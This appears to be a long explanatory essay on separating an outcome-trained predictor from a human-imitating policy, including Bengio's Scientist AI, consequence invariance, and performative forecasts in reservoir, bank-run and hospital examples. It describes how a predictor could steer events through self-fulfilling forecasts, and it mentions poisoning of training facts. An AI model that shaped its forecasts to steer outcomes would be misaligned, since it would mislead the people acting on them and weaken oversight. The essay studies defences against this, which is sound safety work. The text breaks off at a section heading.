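# Separating a reality-tracking predictor from a human-imitating decision policy

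## What is being separated, and what would count as a leak?

A two-part AI system combines a predictor with a policy. The predictor gives probabilities for facts and outcomes and takes no actions. It is *outcome-grounded*, meaning that its developers train and score it against what happened rather than what people said about it. The policy assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. A *human-imitating* policy is trained on records of what people did. A *human-approved* policy takes only actions that a person accepts, or that a model predicts a person would accept. People who favour the division hope to get forecasts better than any human's and behaviour that stays recognisably human. Whether they can get both depends a good deal on how the forecasts are used to choose actions.

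In a hypothetical example, the operator of a reservoir above a town must choose a low, medium or high release of water as a storm approaches. A low release leaves the reservoir nearly full when the storm arrives, while a high release makes room but loses water that farmers will want in August. In the logs, operators in this situation chose low 60% of the time, medium 35% and high 5%. The predictor's estimate of the flood risk is 20% after a low release, 8% after a medium one and 1% after a high one.

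The chance that the town will flood if the release is low is a physical fact about water and concrete, and it can differ from what an operator would say it is. An operator who has seen ten dry years might say 5% when the risk is 20%, and a model that predicts the operator's words perfectly will then also output 5%. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) builds on this difference. It proposes storing most text as a record that someone claimed something, and keeping the plain factual form for things like measurements, proofs and hypotheses. Choosing a release is a separate problem, because even a perfect flood forecast doesn't determine how much August water a given reduction in risk is worth.

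The predictor supplies P(outcome | situation, action), where the bar means "given", and the human-imitating policy is π_H(action | situation), with H for human. The predictor must condition on the action as well as the situation. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) describes a family of models that forecast the future from the situation alone and then infer which action fits that future. In the reservoir example, a forecast from the situation alone gives a flood probability of 0.60 × 20% + 0.35 × 8% + 0.05 × 1%, or about 14.9%. That figure mixes the river's behavior with the operators' habits, so nobody could use it to choose a release. Inferring the action afterward just recovers those habits. Low releases preceded 81% of the floods and 56% of the dry outcomes, and weighting those shares by how often each outcome occurs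 gives 60%, the rate at which operators chose low releases. Plain imitation also reproduces the logged policy if the learner can represent that policy and training finds the exact optimum.

### Why anyone wants both halves

A policy that imitates people also copies their mistakes. A perfect copy of the reservoir operators would release too little water as often as they did. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes a measured example of this problem in chess before proposing a remedy. Maia is a set of chess models that other researchers trained to predict the moves of human players at particular strengths. Its strongest version learned from players rated 1900 to 1999 but appears to play clearly below that level, except in very fast games, where people, like the model, can do little planning.

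The weakest Maia models seem to outplay the people they copy. When a model mostly plays its most likely moves, mistakes particular to one player average out. But averaging can't do much about a mistake that most people make. For example, if most operators release too little water, the average operator does too.

Optimising for outcomes has the opposite problem. AlphaZero learned chess and Go without human games and plays far better than any person, but often in ways that people struggle to follow even when they can query its analysis. This may be tolerable in a game against an opponent, but it is less so where others have to anticipate what the machine will do. Jacob and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which should follow the local convention rather than its own solution. In the reservoir example, a program that only minimises flood risk would do what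 no human operator would and choose the high release before every storm, because its score doesn't include the water needed in August.

### Where the idea comes from

An older proposal keeps the predictor and leaves out the policy. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analysed "Oracle AI", a system that acts on the world only by answering questions, and concluded that even this design is hard to control. In the same year Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, complained that such discussions pictured an agent locked in a box. His essay *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, addressed to a research group that worked on AI risk, proposed "tool AI" instead. His example was Google Maps, which scores several routes and displays the best one. A tool calculates which action scores highest, as an agent does, but it reports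 the result instead of executing the action. A person reads the report and decides what to do, taking the place of the policy.

Karnofsky thought, without high confidence, that intelligence probably always involves considering and scoring actions separately from carrying them out. Some people objected that scoring actions well may require gathering data, which is itself an action. He answered that a tool can treat its data as fixed and print a request for more.

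A person who reads every report is slow and expensive. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed using a prediction of that person's judgement instead. *Approval directed agents* describes an overseer, Hugh, and a machine, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. This requires little more than a loop over the actions and a question-answering system that can assign a probability to any sentence. The system predicts Hugh's judgement, so its knowledge of floods matters only to the extent that his rating would reflect it. Christiano accepted that the quality of Arthur's decisions can't exceed the lesser of Arthur's and Hugh's abilities, though long reflection, assistants and computers may raise Hugh's.

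Imitating humans was a related option, and it was already in use. Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, pointed out that object recognisers copied human labellers and translation systems copied human translators. But a machine whose abilities differ from a person's can't copy that person exactly, and in *Against mimicry* he argued that its behaviour then depends on how it approximates the person. He thought the sensible fallback was to maximise something, such as a rater's score for how well the actions reproduce the intended behaviour. That brings back some of the problems imitation was supposed to avoid.

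*Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes one way around this. The human performs the task in a way the machine can match, while a second model tries to tell their outputs apart. The machine is trained only to pass for the human, so it isn't rewarded for any other consequences of its outputs. However, it can learn only tasks that it and the human can do indistinguishably. Researchers still dispute whether a good imitation of a person is safe. The Scientist AI proposal of Bengio and colleagues relies more on the predictor and leaves any needed agency to a scaffold, ordinary code that selects which questions to ask the model and determines how to use the answers.

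### Three ways to join the parts

With **advice**, the policy takes the forecasts as input, so π_H(action | situation) becomes π_H(action | situation, forecasts). Its action then depends partly on how it learned to respond to the forecasts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that operators who see the three flood risks choose low 25% of the time, medium 60% and high 15%. A policy that imitated them well would choose each option at the same rates.

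With **selection**, the policy proposes several actions and the forecasts rank them. If the reservoir policy makes two independent proposals and the system carries out the one with the lower forecast flood risk, a low release happens only when both proposals are low. The probability of that is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. A high release happens if either proposal is high, which is just under 10% of the time. With ten proposals, the probability of a low release falls below 1% and that of a high release rises to about 40%, although the policy has not changed.

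With a **veto**, a guardrail blocks any action whose predicted probability of harm is too high. A limit of 10% blocks the low release. If the policy then redraws until an action passes, it chooses medium 87.5% of the time and high 12.5%. A limit of 5% leaves only the high release, so a modest change in the limit can leave the policy with only an action that operators took one time in twenty. A system can also withhold its answer instead of redrawing. The design of Bengio and colleagues does this when the predicted risk of releasing the answer, compared with abstaining, is too great, and withholding can trigger a safe fallback.

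All three arrangements move the actions away from the logs, and KL divergence is the usual measure of how far. For a combined system π and the human policy π_H, with the situation held fixed, it is

D_KL(π ‖ π_H) = Σ π(a) ln[π(a) / π_H(a)],

where the sum runs over the actions a. In words: watch the system act, note for each action how many times likelier the system was to take it than the human policy, take the natural logarithm of that ratio, and average. The unit is the nat. Identical policies score zero. A system that always makes the high release scores ln(1/0.05), about 3 nats. The 10% veto multiplies each surviving probability by 2.5 and so scores ln 2.5, about 0.92.

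The divergence depends on the order of the two policies. In the veto case, swapping them makes it infinite, because logged operators often make a low release and the vetoed system never does. For the same reason, a system that opens a gate no operator ever opened, even once in a thousand storms, has an infinite divergence from the record, even if opening that gate is harmless.

Jacob and colleagues use the measure as a penalty in a game-playing algorithm, which maximises expected reward minus λ × D_KL(π ‖ τ). Here π is the combined system's policy and τ is the base policy, trained on human games. Raising λ keeps play closer to human play and gives the reward less influence.

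### Humanlike by which standard?

By one standard, the system is "humanlike" if it chooses low, medium and high as often as the logged operators did. Any response to the flood forecasts then counts against it, even the response a sensible operator would have. The alternative is to match what a person would do if given the same forecasts, though the logs may not include any operator who had them.

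The two standards don't always conflict. When Jacob and colleagues added a search over future moves to the strongest Maia model, its accuracy in predicting the moves of players at its own level rose from 53.2% to 54.3%. Accuracy fell to 52.4% when they let the search override the human model more freely. People look ahead too, so a model that does some search resembles them more closely than one that does none.

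A *leak* is a change in the system's actions, caused by the predictor, that goes beyond what a person given the same forecasts would do or approve. If a badly trained policy makes too many high releases before it has seen any forecast, that is an imitation error, not a leak. Finding a leak requires comparing the system's actions with and without the forecasts, then comparing that difference with how the forecasts would change what a person would do or approve.

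*Human in counterfactual loop*, Christiano's nearest precedent, suggests a source of data on the informed operator. The system consults a human on a random share of decisions, perhaps 0.001%, gives them the relevant context, and otherwise acts on its prediction of what the human would have said. If that context includes the flood forecasts, the consultations provide direct samples of that operator's decisions.

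The agent and the human whose approval it predicts have to use the same forecasts. *Approval directed agents* describes a case where Arthur, the agent, thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing but believes that Hugh, the human, knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, Arthur drives across, because crossing is 99% likely to be the best action. If Hugh knew only what Arthur knew, he might well have told Arthur to stop.

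The table applies both standards to the reservoir. Every figure is invented or calculated from invented ones, and the divergences are in nats.

| Arrangement | Low / medium / high | Flood risk | KL from logged operators | KL from informed operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged operators | 60 / 35 / 5% | 14.9% | 0 | 0.28 |
| Informed operators (advice) | 25 / 60 / 15% | 10.0% | 0.27 | 0 |
| Selection from two proposals | 36 / 54 / 10% | 11.6% | 0.12 | 0.03 |
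| Selection from ten proposals | 1 / 59 / 40% | 5.3% | 1.12 | 0.37 |
| Veto above 10% risk | 0 / 87.5 / 12.5% | 7.1% | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Always the lowest risk | 0 / 0 / 100% | 1.0% | 3.00 | 1.90 |

A system that ignores the forecasts matches the record perfectly but is 0.28 nats from the informed operators. Selecting from two proposals departs from the record and comes much closer to those operators. The design exists to give the predictor this useful influence, so the definition of a leak should not include it. Selecting from ten proposals overshoots, making high releases 40% of the time, compared with 15% for informed operators. It also has half their flood risk, so the overshoot would look like an improvement if the system were judged by floods alone.

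Whether it is a leak still depends on the words "or approve". An informed operator might accept a high release when asked, even if they would not have chosen it. If that is true of every such release, the ten-proposal system passes on approval but fails on imitation. I would not give that pass much weight, because approval of single actions is weak evidence that the operator would accept how often they happen. The same operator could approve each high release before each storm and still object strongly to the empty reservoir in August.

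## Can a predictor be trained to describe the world without steering it?

Publishing a forecast can change the outcome it predicts, which the reservoir example left out by taking the flood forecasts as given. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who has to predict the result of the World Cup. He can make sure he is right by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly. A predictor can affect outcomes through the people who act on its answers, so if training rewards accuracy measured after they have acted, it also rewards answers that make themselves true. The test for a leak would not detect this, because it compares the system with a person who reads the same forecasts, and a slanted forecast would distort the decisions of both.

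Yoshua Bengio founded the Montreal nonprofit LawZero to develop Scientist AI, whose predictor is meant to have no incentive to steer the world. The design changes the training data and the training target, and restricts what training may reward.

### From a claim to a probability

Bengio and colleagues want an automated pipeline to separate facts from claims in the training data. The pipeline would enter measurements, proofs and the output of executed code as facts, and everything else as communication acts, which record that a particular source wrote particular words in a particular place on a particular date. Such a record is true even when the words in it are false, because it records only that the source wrote them.

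Suppose the reservoir's maintenance log contains the line "spillway gate works". The pipeline stores the fact that an inspector wrote it. During training, the system must consider the statement that the gate works as one possible explanation for the line. Nobody has observed whether that statement is true, so it is a hidden (or latent) variable, and the predictor has to give it a probability. A second model, the Explainer, proposes other hidden statements that might account for the record, such as that the inspector was in a hurry.

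Some invented numbers show how this differs from imitation. Say that 80% of such gates work. Inspectors write "works" for 95% of the good gates and for 40% of the bad ones, because some of them skip the test. After reading the log, the probability that the gate works is

0.80 × 0.95 / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.40) = 0.76 / 0.84, or about 90%.

A language model trained to continue the log would learn that inspectors write "works" 84% of the time, which answers a different question.

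The paper argues that the predictor is likely to use the hidden fact, rather than memorise what inspectors write, because one fact can explain many observations. A jammed gate explains the log entry, a repair invoice, a strange water-level reading and an angry email, while a model without that fact needs a separate explanation for each. The paper lists this as an assumption that experiments should test.

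The target of training is a Bayesian posterior. The starting point is a prior, P₀, over causal models, which are programs that specify how each variable depends on others. The prior spreads its weight widely but favours shorter programs. Conditioning it on the whole dataset D_n gives

P_n(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D_n),

the probability of statement y given context x and all the records. Nobody can compute this exactly, so a neural network Q approximates it. The training loss has to be zero when Q equals P_n and positive otherwise. If the records leave a question open, the right answer is an uncertain one, and the loss gives Q no credit for sounding surer than the data allow.

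The loss also penalises contradictions between the predictor's answers. If the flood risk is 5% with a working gate and 60% with a jammed one, and the gate works with probability 90%, the overall risk is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60% = 10.5%. If the predictor gives 5% when asked for the overall risk directly, its answers are inconsistent. A guardrail that blocks actions above 10% risk could then allow or block the same action depending on how the scaffold phrased the question.

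*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether ordinary language models already avoid such contradictions. Each question supplied records, such as a news source's past reports, and left something hidden, such as whether the source was careful. In separate calls, the model gave the overall probability of an event, the probability of each hidden state, and the probability of the event in each state. Seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts. On average, the overall probability GPT-6.1 Sol gave differed by only 1.5 percentage points from the one implied by its other answers, and Claude Opus 5.5's differed by only 1.9. Other models did worse, especially on fictional claims that chained several facts together and came with only verbal evidence. On those claims, Claude Haiku 5.5's average gap was as large as the gap between 50% and 69%.

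Within every model, the answers with the largest contradictions also tended to have the largest errors, partly because two different answers to one question can't both be right. Developers can still use contradictions to find suspect answers without knowing the truth, though a consistent answer may also be wrong. The two best models were nearly consistent without special training, so harder questions are needed to show that the new loss is useful.

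The tagging is less developed than the mathematics. Bengio and colleagues specify what the pipeline must produce but not how to build it. The boundary between facts and claims is also loose. They store scientific theories as claims that people have made, but allow designers to promote some of them to facts. LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a fact. Almost everyone would agree with that example, but somebody has to decide when a theory counts as a fact, and a wrong decision would train the predictor on an error labelled as fact.

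After Bengio (2025) presented the idea in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, an audience member raised a related worry that an attacker who knew how the sorting worked could plant false facts. Bengio replied that anything doubtful goes in as a claim. That makes poisoning harder but leaves few examples in the factual form, so the predictor must learn to use that form mostly from hidden variables. When asked which part might prove hardest, he said he couldn't completely rule out that the meaning of those variables would drift from the words that name them. For example, a variable named "the gate works" might come to track whether an inspector would sign for the gate, which is close to whether it works but not the same.

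### What training may not reward

The case for the predictor's neutrality rests on *consequence invariance*, the requirement that the loss, the rule for updating the network and the choice among saved versions never favour a predictor because of what its answers bring about. The predictor may still forecast consequences, such as how likely a flood is after a low release or after an announcement, so long as training scores the answer against the fixed dataset.

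Bengio drew two practical rules from this. The predictor must not have two-way interaction with the world during training, which excludes online reinforcement learning on real prediction errors. Training also must not reward the system for effects it merely anticipates. If developers later observe what the predictor's answers caused, they can add those observations to the dataset for a future training run as ordinary records.

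Bengio and colleagues illustrate the rule's purpose with a marker that moves left or right along a number line, one step at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals whatever probability the predictor announces, between 25% and 75%, so every announcement in that range is correct. A predictor could steer the marker to +10 by announcing 75% whenever the marker is left of +10 and 25% whenever it is right of +10. Its predictions would be perfectly calibrated, so it would pass any accuracy test.

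The formal definition uses symmetry to detect the problem. It applies to every reshuffling of the future that leaves the past alone and preserves the prior's probabilities, such as swapping left and right in this game. An invariant predictor must give the same answers after the reshuffling, once the questions are relabelled to match. If it pulls the marker towards +10 from one position, it must pull equally hard towards −10 from the mirrored position, so it cannot steer the marker to +10 from everywhere. Training is invariant if it treats a predictor and its reshuffled counterpart alike.

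The definition still allows a predictor to steer the marker to 0, because doing so looks the same in the mirror. More generally, the protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has and whether the predictor's language can express them. The authors do not analyse either question. They also accept that testers would struggle to verify the property from a predictor's answers, so developers have to build it into the training.

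### The safety bound

A predictor that matched the posterior exactly would be consequence-invariant, but training never gets that far. The main theorem concerns the imperfect predictors along the way. Designers first name a harmful event H and a tolerance for it. A predictor is *dangerous* if using it, with the guardrail on, raises the log-odds of H by more than the tolerance, compared with never answering. (The log-odds of a probability p is ln[p/(1 − p)].) At every step of training, the theorem gives

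P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

If we created an enormous number of predictors with random weights and sorted them into narrow bands by training loss, some fraction of each band would be dangerous. R_shell is the largest such fraction, and C_bad is the largest factor by which training increases the dangerous fraction within a band. If at most one predictor in a million is dangerous in each band and training multiplies that fraction by no more than a thousand, the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a thousand. If training can multiply it by a million, the bound is 1, which is useless.

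The proof takes a few lines. The dangerous fraction in each band is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over the bands is also at most C_bad × R_shell. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on whether C_bad and R_shell are small, and according to the paper, neither is directly computable in practice.

They argue that R_shell is small because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. They imagine the predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that slowly damages 100 users over 100 critical turns each. The guardrail would have to wrongly judge all 10,000 turns safe. If one predictor in a hundred made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction of predictors making all of them would be 10^−20,000.

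Bengio and colleagues call this figure illustrative, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. Without independence, though, the figure is much less convincing. A predictor that had never learned that growing dependence on a chatbot is harmful could misjudge all 10,000 turns because of that one gap. In the appendix, they concede that dangerous predictors may be common if the harmful errors lie in directions where the loss hardly changes. Sampling won't settle how common they are, because random weights almost never produce a competent predictor, so the low-loss bands that matter most can't be sampled directly. Bengio and colleagues propose searching narrow bands for dangerous predictors, and accept that such a search can refute a small R_shell but can't certify one.

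Go shows why the second factor matters. Bengio estimated that if one move in a hundred is good and a player needs about a hundred good moves, random play wins with probability 10^−200. AlphaZero learned to win anyway because its training rewarded winning. In the theorem's terms, the reward multiplied a tiny fraction by an enormous factor. Consequence invariance is the reason to hope that harm won't be amplified in the same way, since training never gets a signal that points towards it. This doesn't guarantee that C_bad equals 1, because training responds to gradients and other features of the network, and dangerous predictors could happen to share the features it favours.

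The bound also depends on assumptions that the theorem does not prove. One is that a perfect posterior, used with the guardrail, would keep the total risk within the tolerance, but many individually acceptable answers could together exceed it. The definition of danger uses the posterior's own estimate of harm, so it misses hazards for which the data contain no evidence. It also treats giving no answer as the safe default, but at the reservoir this might lead the operators to return to low releases and a 20% flood risk.

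*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the paper, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of the predictor.

### Is it really not an agent?

Some critics of the original proposal thought it separated predictors from agents too sharply. A program that classifies chess moves by quality becomes a chess player as soon as someone carries out the moves it rates best, even if nothing inside the program changes.

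Defenders answered that what matters is how training selected the outputs. A system trained for years on a company's share price would almost certainly become a powerful agent, because training would have kept whatever moved the price. A system scored on each answer against fixed records has not been selected that way, even if someone later acts on its answers. Defenders accept that this is a matter of degree. The paper's answer to the chess example is to put any agency into the scaffold, where people can read and audit the criteria. This moves the problem somewhere more visible. Whether a scaffold's factual questions could together act as a planner is a separate question.

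The critics followed with a harder objection, that if predictors trained this way need much more computing power to reach a given level of ability, the extra power might bring back some of the agency that the method removed. Nobody has worked out the net effect. In an April 2026 interview for the organisation 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin doubted Bengio's suggestion that the method might even produce more capable systems, since AI companies would then be investing in it. Bengio replied that he hadn't yet published the mathematics and that competition kept the companies focused on small changes to their current methods. The paper has since appeared but contains no experiments on capability. A frontier-scale version would cost billions of dollars, and LawZero had raised about $35 million.

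Another objection is that a system that only reads can't learn what causes what. At the reservoir, operators may save high releases for the worst storms. The logs could then show more floods after high releases than after low ones, and a predictor that treated this correlation as causal would recommend keeping the reservoir full. More logs of the same kind wouldn't correct the error.

This problem has partial solutions. The dataset can include other people's experiments, causes come before their effects, and human writing is full of causal claims that are usually right. A scaffold can also propose new experiments whose results enter a later dataset. This is enough where someone has recorded the severity of each storm or varied the releases for unrelated reasons. Elsewhere, the answers a policy needs, such as what happens if we release more, depend heavily on the predictor's prior.

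### Forecasters trained on real outcomes

Other developers have trained existing language models more directly, on questions whose answers are already known. The model reads the news up to some date, reasons about whether an event will happen and gives a probability p. The developers look up the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and typically reward the model with −(p − y)². The squared error (p − y)² is the Brier score, and lower is better. Reinforcement learning then makes the kinds of reasoning that earned good scores more common.

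*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) compared its forecasters with frontier reasoning models on 1,265 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. An ensemble of the trained models was more accurate and better calibrated, and it made a profit on hypothetical trades. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that training on outcomes has improved Brier scores by 5–10% in this line of work. *Future-as-Label* (2026), which used outcomes as the only reward, also found substantial gains in accuracy and calibration over pretrained baselines.

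In those studies, the developers mostly chose what the model would read. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) also rewarded the search for evidence. They built an environment from more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions and trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a small open model, in a single pass. The model could search the web, read pages and look up financial data, while filters hid anything that appeared after each question's cutoff. Calibration improved by 30–40%, and the average number of searches per attempt fell from 3.8 to 2.25.

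On 265 questions, the trained model had a "soft-Brier" score of 0.254, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, a much larger model that was no longer new by then. A gap of 0.002 on so few questions is weak evidence that either model forecasts better. The difference in cost is more convincing, since the small model cost about 5% as much. The scores also don't establish that either model forecasts well. Answering 50% to every question would score 0.25 on the ordinary Brier scale, though soft-Brier may use a different scale.

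Outcome training has a known fault that the Bayesian target is meant to avoid. After enough passes through the same questions, models drift towards forecasts of 0% and 100%. Suppose 100 training questions each had a 30% chance of resolving yes, and 30 did. Answering 30% every time gives an average squared error of 0.21, but a model that memorises the outcomes gets an error of zero. Developers stop training early to limit this. A posterior wouldn't drift in this way, because certainty about unseen questions would contradict the uncertainty in the data.

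These forecasters meet the core condition of consequence invariance when developers train them on events that are already over, because the outcome was fixed before the model answered and no answer could have influenced its own reward. If later news slipped through the filters, the model would be rewarded for looking up answers, which would spoil the measurement of its forecasting skill but wouldn't teach it to steer. The models still fall short of Scientist AI because they begin as language models trained on untagged human text, which Bengio and colleagues rule out for their predictor. That earlier training may also have given them goals or habits that the new reward doesn't remove.

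*FutureWorld* (2026) trains models online from real prediction errors, which Bengio had explicitly ruled out. Its system generates about 2,047 questions a day about events that haven't happened yet, collects a model's forecasts, waits for the outcomes and then updates the model. Three open models improved over successive days of training. The practical danger is small if nobody outside the experiment sees the forecasts. It would grow if the same loop ran on a service whose users trade, vote or withdraw money based on its answers.

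*Future-as-Label* describes the outcomes as independent of the model, which is reasonable only if few people consult its forecasts. Training code that was harmless can therefore begin to reward steering once the forecaster is widely used. Repeated forecasts give the model another way to influence events. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains agents on dated research tasks and uses an event's eventual outcome to score decisions made at several points in time. This is safe with archived events, but in a live version, an early forecast could alter the news that the model reads before its next one.

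### When the forecast changes the outcome

Researchers call a forecast *performative* if publishing it changes the probability of the event. A bank run is the standard example. Suppose a regulator could publish either of two forecasts and be correct. If it publishes a 30% chance of a run, a few depositors leave and the chance is 30%. If it publishes 98%, nearly everyone tries to withdraw their money and the chance is 98%.

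For a correct forecast p, the expected squared error is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p),

which is 0.21 at 30% and about 0.02 at 98%. A predictor that training rewards for accuracy after publication therefore does about ten times better by publishing the forecast that ruins the bank. Logarithmic scoring gives the same ranking, with expected losses of 0.61 and 0.10. No hostility to banks is involved. A near-certain event is easier to predict, and the predictor has a way to make the event near-certain.

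The reward can also favour incorrect forecasts. Suppose now that the chance of a run is 20% if the regulator publishes 0%, and rises by half a percentage point for every point in the published figure. The only correct forecast is 40%, because 20 + 40/2 = 40. If the regulator publishes a forecast q, the expected squared error is 0.2 + 0.1q, which is 0.24 when q is 0.4 but falls to its minimum of 0.2 when q is zero. The best-scoring predictor therefore forecasts a 0% chance of a run when the real chance is 20%.

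*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), by Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors, studies which reward would fix this. A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster that can't affect the event does best by reporting its honest belief. When the forecast can affect the event, the paper counts it as honest if it is a *fixed point*, meaning it still matches the forecaster's belief after publication. For yes-or-no events, the paper gives scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to a fixed point.

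One way to do this is with an exponential rule, under which the reward for publishing q is e^(Kq) × [1 + K(y − q)]. Here y is again the outcome, and K is a constant the designer picks. A larger K penalizes inaccuracy more heavily relative to the gain from shifting the event. In the example above, with K = 10, the forecast with the highest expected reward is 50%, and publishing it makes the true chance 45%. With K = 100, that forecast is 41% and the true chance is 40.5%.

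That rule would make the first bank worse off. A correct forecast of p scores e^(Kp) on average, so with K = 10 the run at 98% scores about 900 times as high as the calm at 30%. Reversing the sign of K makes the calm score higher. Unless a rule scores the two equally, its designer also determines which bank survives. Oesterheld and co-authors show that several other set-ups, including repeated retraining and prediction markets, lead to fixed points or close to them. This helps with honesty, but both forecasts for the first bank are honest in that sense.

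### Removing the incentive

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a different remedy, the *counterfactual oracle*. On randomly chosen occasions, say one in a hundred, a machine seals the forecast so that nobody can read it, waits for the outcome and scores the forecast against it. On all other occasions, people read the forecast but the predictor gets no score, so it gains nothing by influencing them. If a bank has a 10% chance of a run when nobody reads the forecast, the best answer is 10%.

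But 10% is the risk if nobody hears the forecast. If a regulator publishes it, the risk may rise to 15%, and training never rewarded the predictor for warning of that. The method also discards 99% of the feedback. In serious cases, scoring a sealed warning means letting a disaster go ahead that people could have prevented. The seal also fails if another copy of the predictor publishes a forecast for the same bank, because the sealed copy can still score better by matching the panic that the published forecast causes.

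Bengio and colleagues have the scaffold ask about hypothetical announcements instead. "What is the chance of a run if we publish 30%?" and "What is it if we publish 98%?" are ordinary factual questions with separate answers, and training never rewards the predictor for the announcement that follows. The scaffold looks for a figure q that satisfies

q = Q(run | context, do(publish q)),

where "do" means that the system sets the published figure by choice. It finds both 30% and 98%, and an explicit rule, such as taking the fixed point with the lower risk of harm, chooses 30%. Someone is still steering the bank, but the criterion is written down where an auditor can see it.

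This works less well if no fixed point exists. Suppose the central bank lends the bank money whenever the published risk of a run is at least 50%. The risk is 5% if it lends and 60% if it doesn't, so no published figure can be right. The paper suggests that the scaffold could then choose a forecast with roughly the smallest gap between the published and actual risk. Here it would publish 49%, so the central bank wouldn't lend and the risk of a run would be 60%. Publishing 50% would be much less accurate but much safer, because the central bank would lend. A scaffold designed to limit harm would have to publish a number known to be wrong, or withhold the number and send the central bank the two conditional forecasts.

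Learning to answer the hypothetical questions is also hard. If the regulator always publishes the calmer figure, nobody sees what would have happened if it had published 98%, so the predictor's answer can't be checked. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding small artificial cases of performative prediction to the training data, but it's doubtful that these would teach a predictor much about real depositors.

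### Accurate forecasts that harm patients

Hospitals already use forecasts to decide who gets treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) addresses the harm that can follow even when the forecasts are accurate. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives an example with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. ECMO is scarce and has serious complications, so a hospital might reasonably refuse it to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. A model might put patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant in that group. Once the hospital stops treating them, more of them die. If ECMO then improves, nobody notices, because nobody in the group receives it.

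The model can look more accurate when patients do worse. Suppose it predicts 9% survival from old records, but with today's machines 30% of these patients would survive if treated, and only 2% survive without treatment. The model's expected squared error would be about 0.25 if the hospital treated them and is about 0.02 when it refuses, so an auditor checking the model's accuracy would favour keeping the policy of refusing treatment.

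Consequence invariance wouldn't prevent this. The developers may have trained the model on fixed records, with no reward for anything it caused. The harm comes from the hospital's 10% rule and from asking the model the wrong question. The doctors need the chance of survival with ECMO and the chance without it, just as the reservoir policy needs a separate flood forecast for each release. If the model could estimate both correctly, a 30% chance with ECMO against 2% without it would make a strong case for treatment. But estimates of survival with ECMO based on the old records are wrong, and refusing these patients ECMO prevents any new records of how they do with it.

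Some of these prophecies don't change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes *transformative* cases, where the forecast changes what happens, from *operative* ones, where it changes only how the same outcome comes about. In an operative case, doctors may respond to a forecast of death by withdrawing treatment from a patient who would have died anyway. The record looks the same as that of a patient who died after treatment was withdrawn but could have lived with it, so doctors who rely on such records can't learn which forecasts were wrong.

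A predictor of the Scientist AI type could carry this problem from one training run to the next. Bengio and colleagues allow the results of earlier forecasts into later datasets, where each death is a true and correctly tagged fact. Unless the record also includes the forecast and the decision that followed, the next predictor will attribute the effect of the refusal to the disease.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. With enough data, developers could also pick out the patients whose doctors never saw an AI forecast, or who received treatment despite a bad one. These patients serve the same purpose as the sealed forecasts in a counterfactual oracle. Using only them shrinks the dataset, and a hospital that always follows the model will have no such patients to learn from.

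## What does a humanlike policy do with forecasts that people never had?

The hospital that refused ECMO had a rule for acting on a forecast, though a bad one. A policy trained to imitate people may have no such rule, because the people it learned from never saw forecasts like these. This matters most under advice, where the policy reads the forecasts as part of its input.

The reservoir operators made their logged choices without flood forecasts. Suppose the developers now add a forecast field, blank in every old record, to the policy's input. Three different policies could all choose low, medium and high releases at the logged rates of 60%, 35% and 5% when the field is blank. When the field shows the flood risk of each release, the first policy ignores it and keeps the same rates. The second follows it and always makes the high release. The third weighs it as the informed operators would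 and makes the medium release most often.

Imitation training usually measures a policy's loss as the average of −ln π(action) over the logged actions. All three policies have a loss of 0.82 nats per record, the lowest any policy can reach on these logs, so more records of the same kind would not distinguish them.

The policy's response to forecasts therefore depends on something other than the logs. In a network trained from scratch, that could be little more than the random initial weights on the forecast field. A language model has a better starting point because its training text describes people who received storm warnings and medical prognoses. But most of those forecasts were of human quality, and people learned to discount them. An operator who thinks the flood risk is 5% and hears 20% from a weather office that is often wrong might settle on 10%. How much to discount a much better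 forecaster depends on its track record, so "what a person given the same forecasts would do" also depends on what that person knows about the forecaster.

Running the predictor on old storms to fill in the blank fields doesn't show what the operators would have done on reading "20%". The imitator can then learn a single response to forecasts from the logs, but it is the response of people who hadn't read them. If the operators followed the calendar, the imitator learns to ignore forecasts. If they watched the same clouds that the predictor uses, forecasts and releases rise together, and the imitator's response reflects how well the operators read clouds.

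### Copy advised people, or ask them

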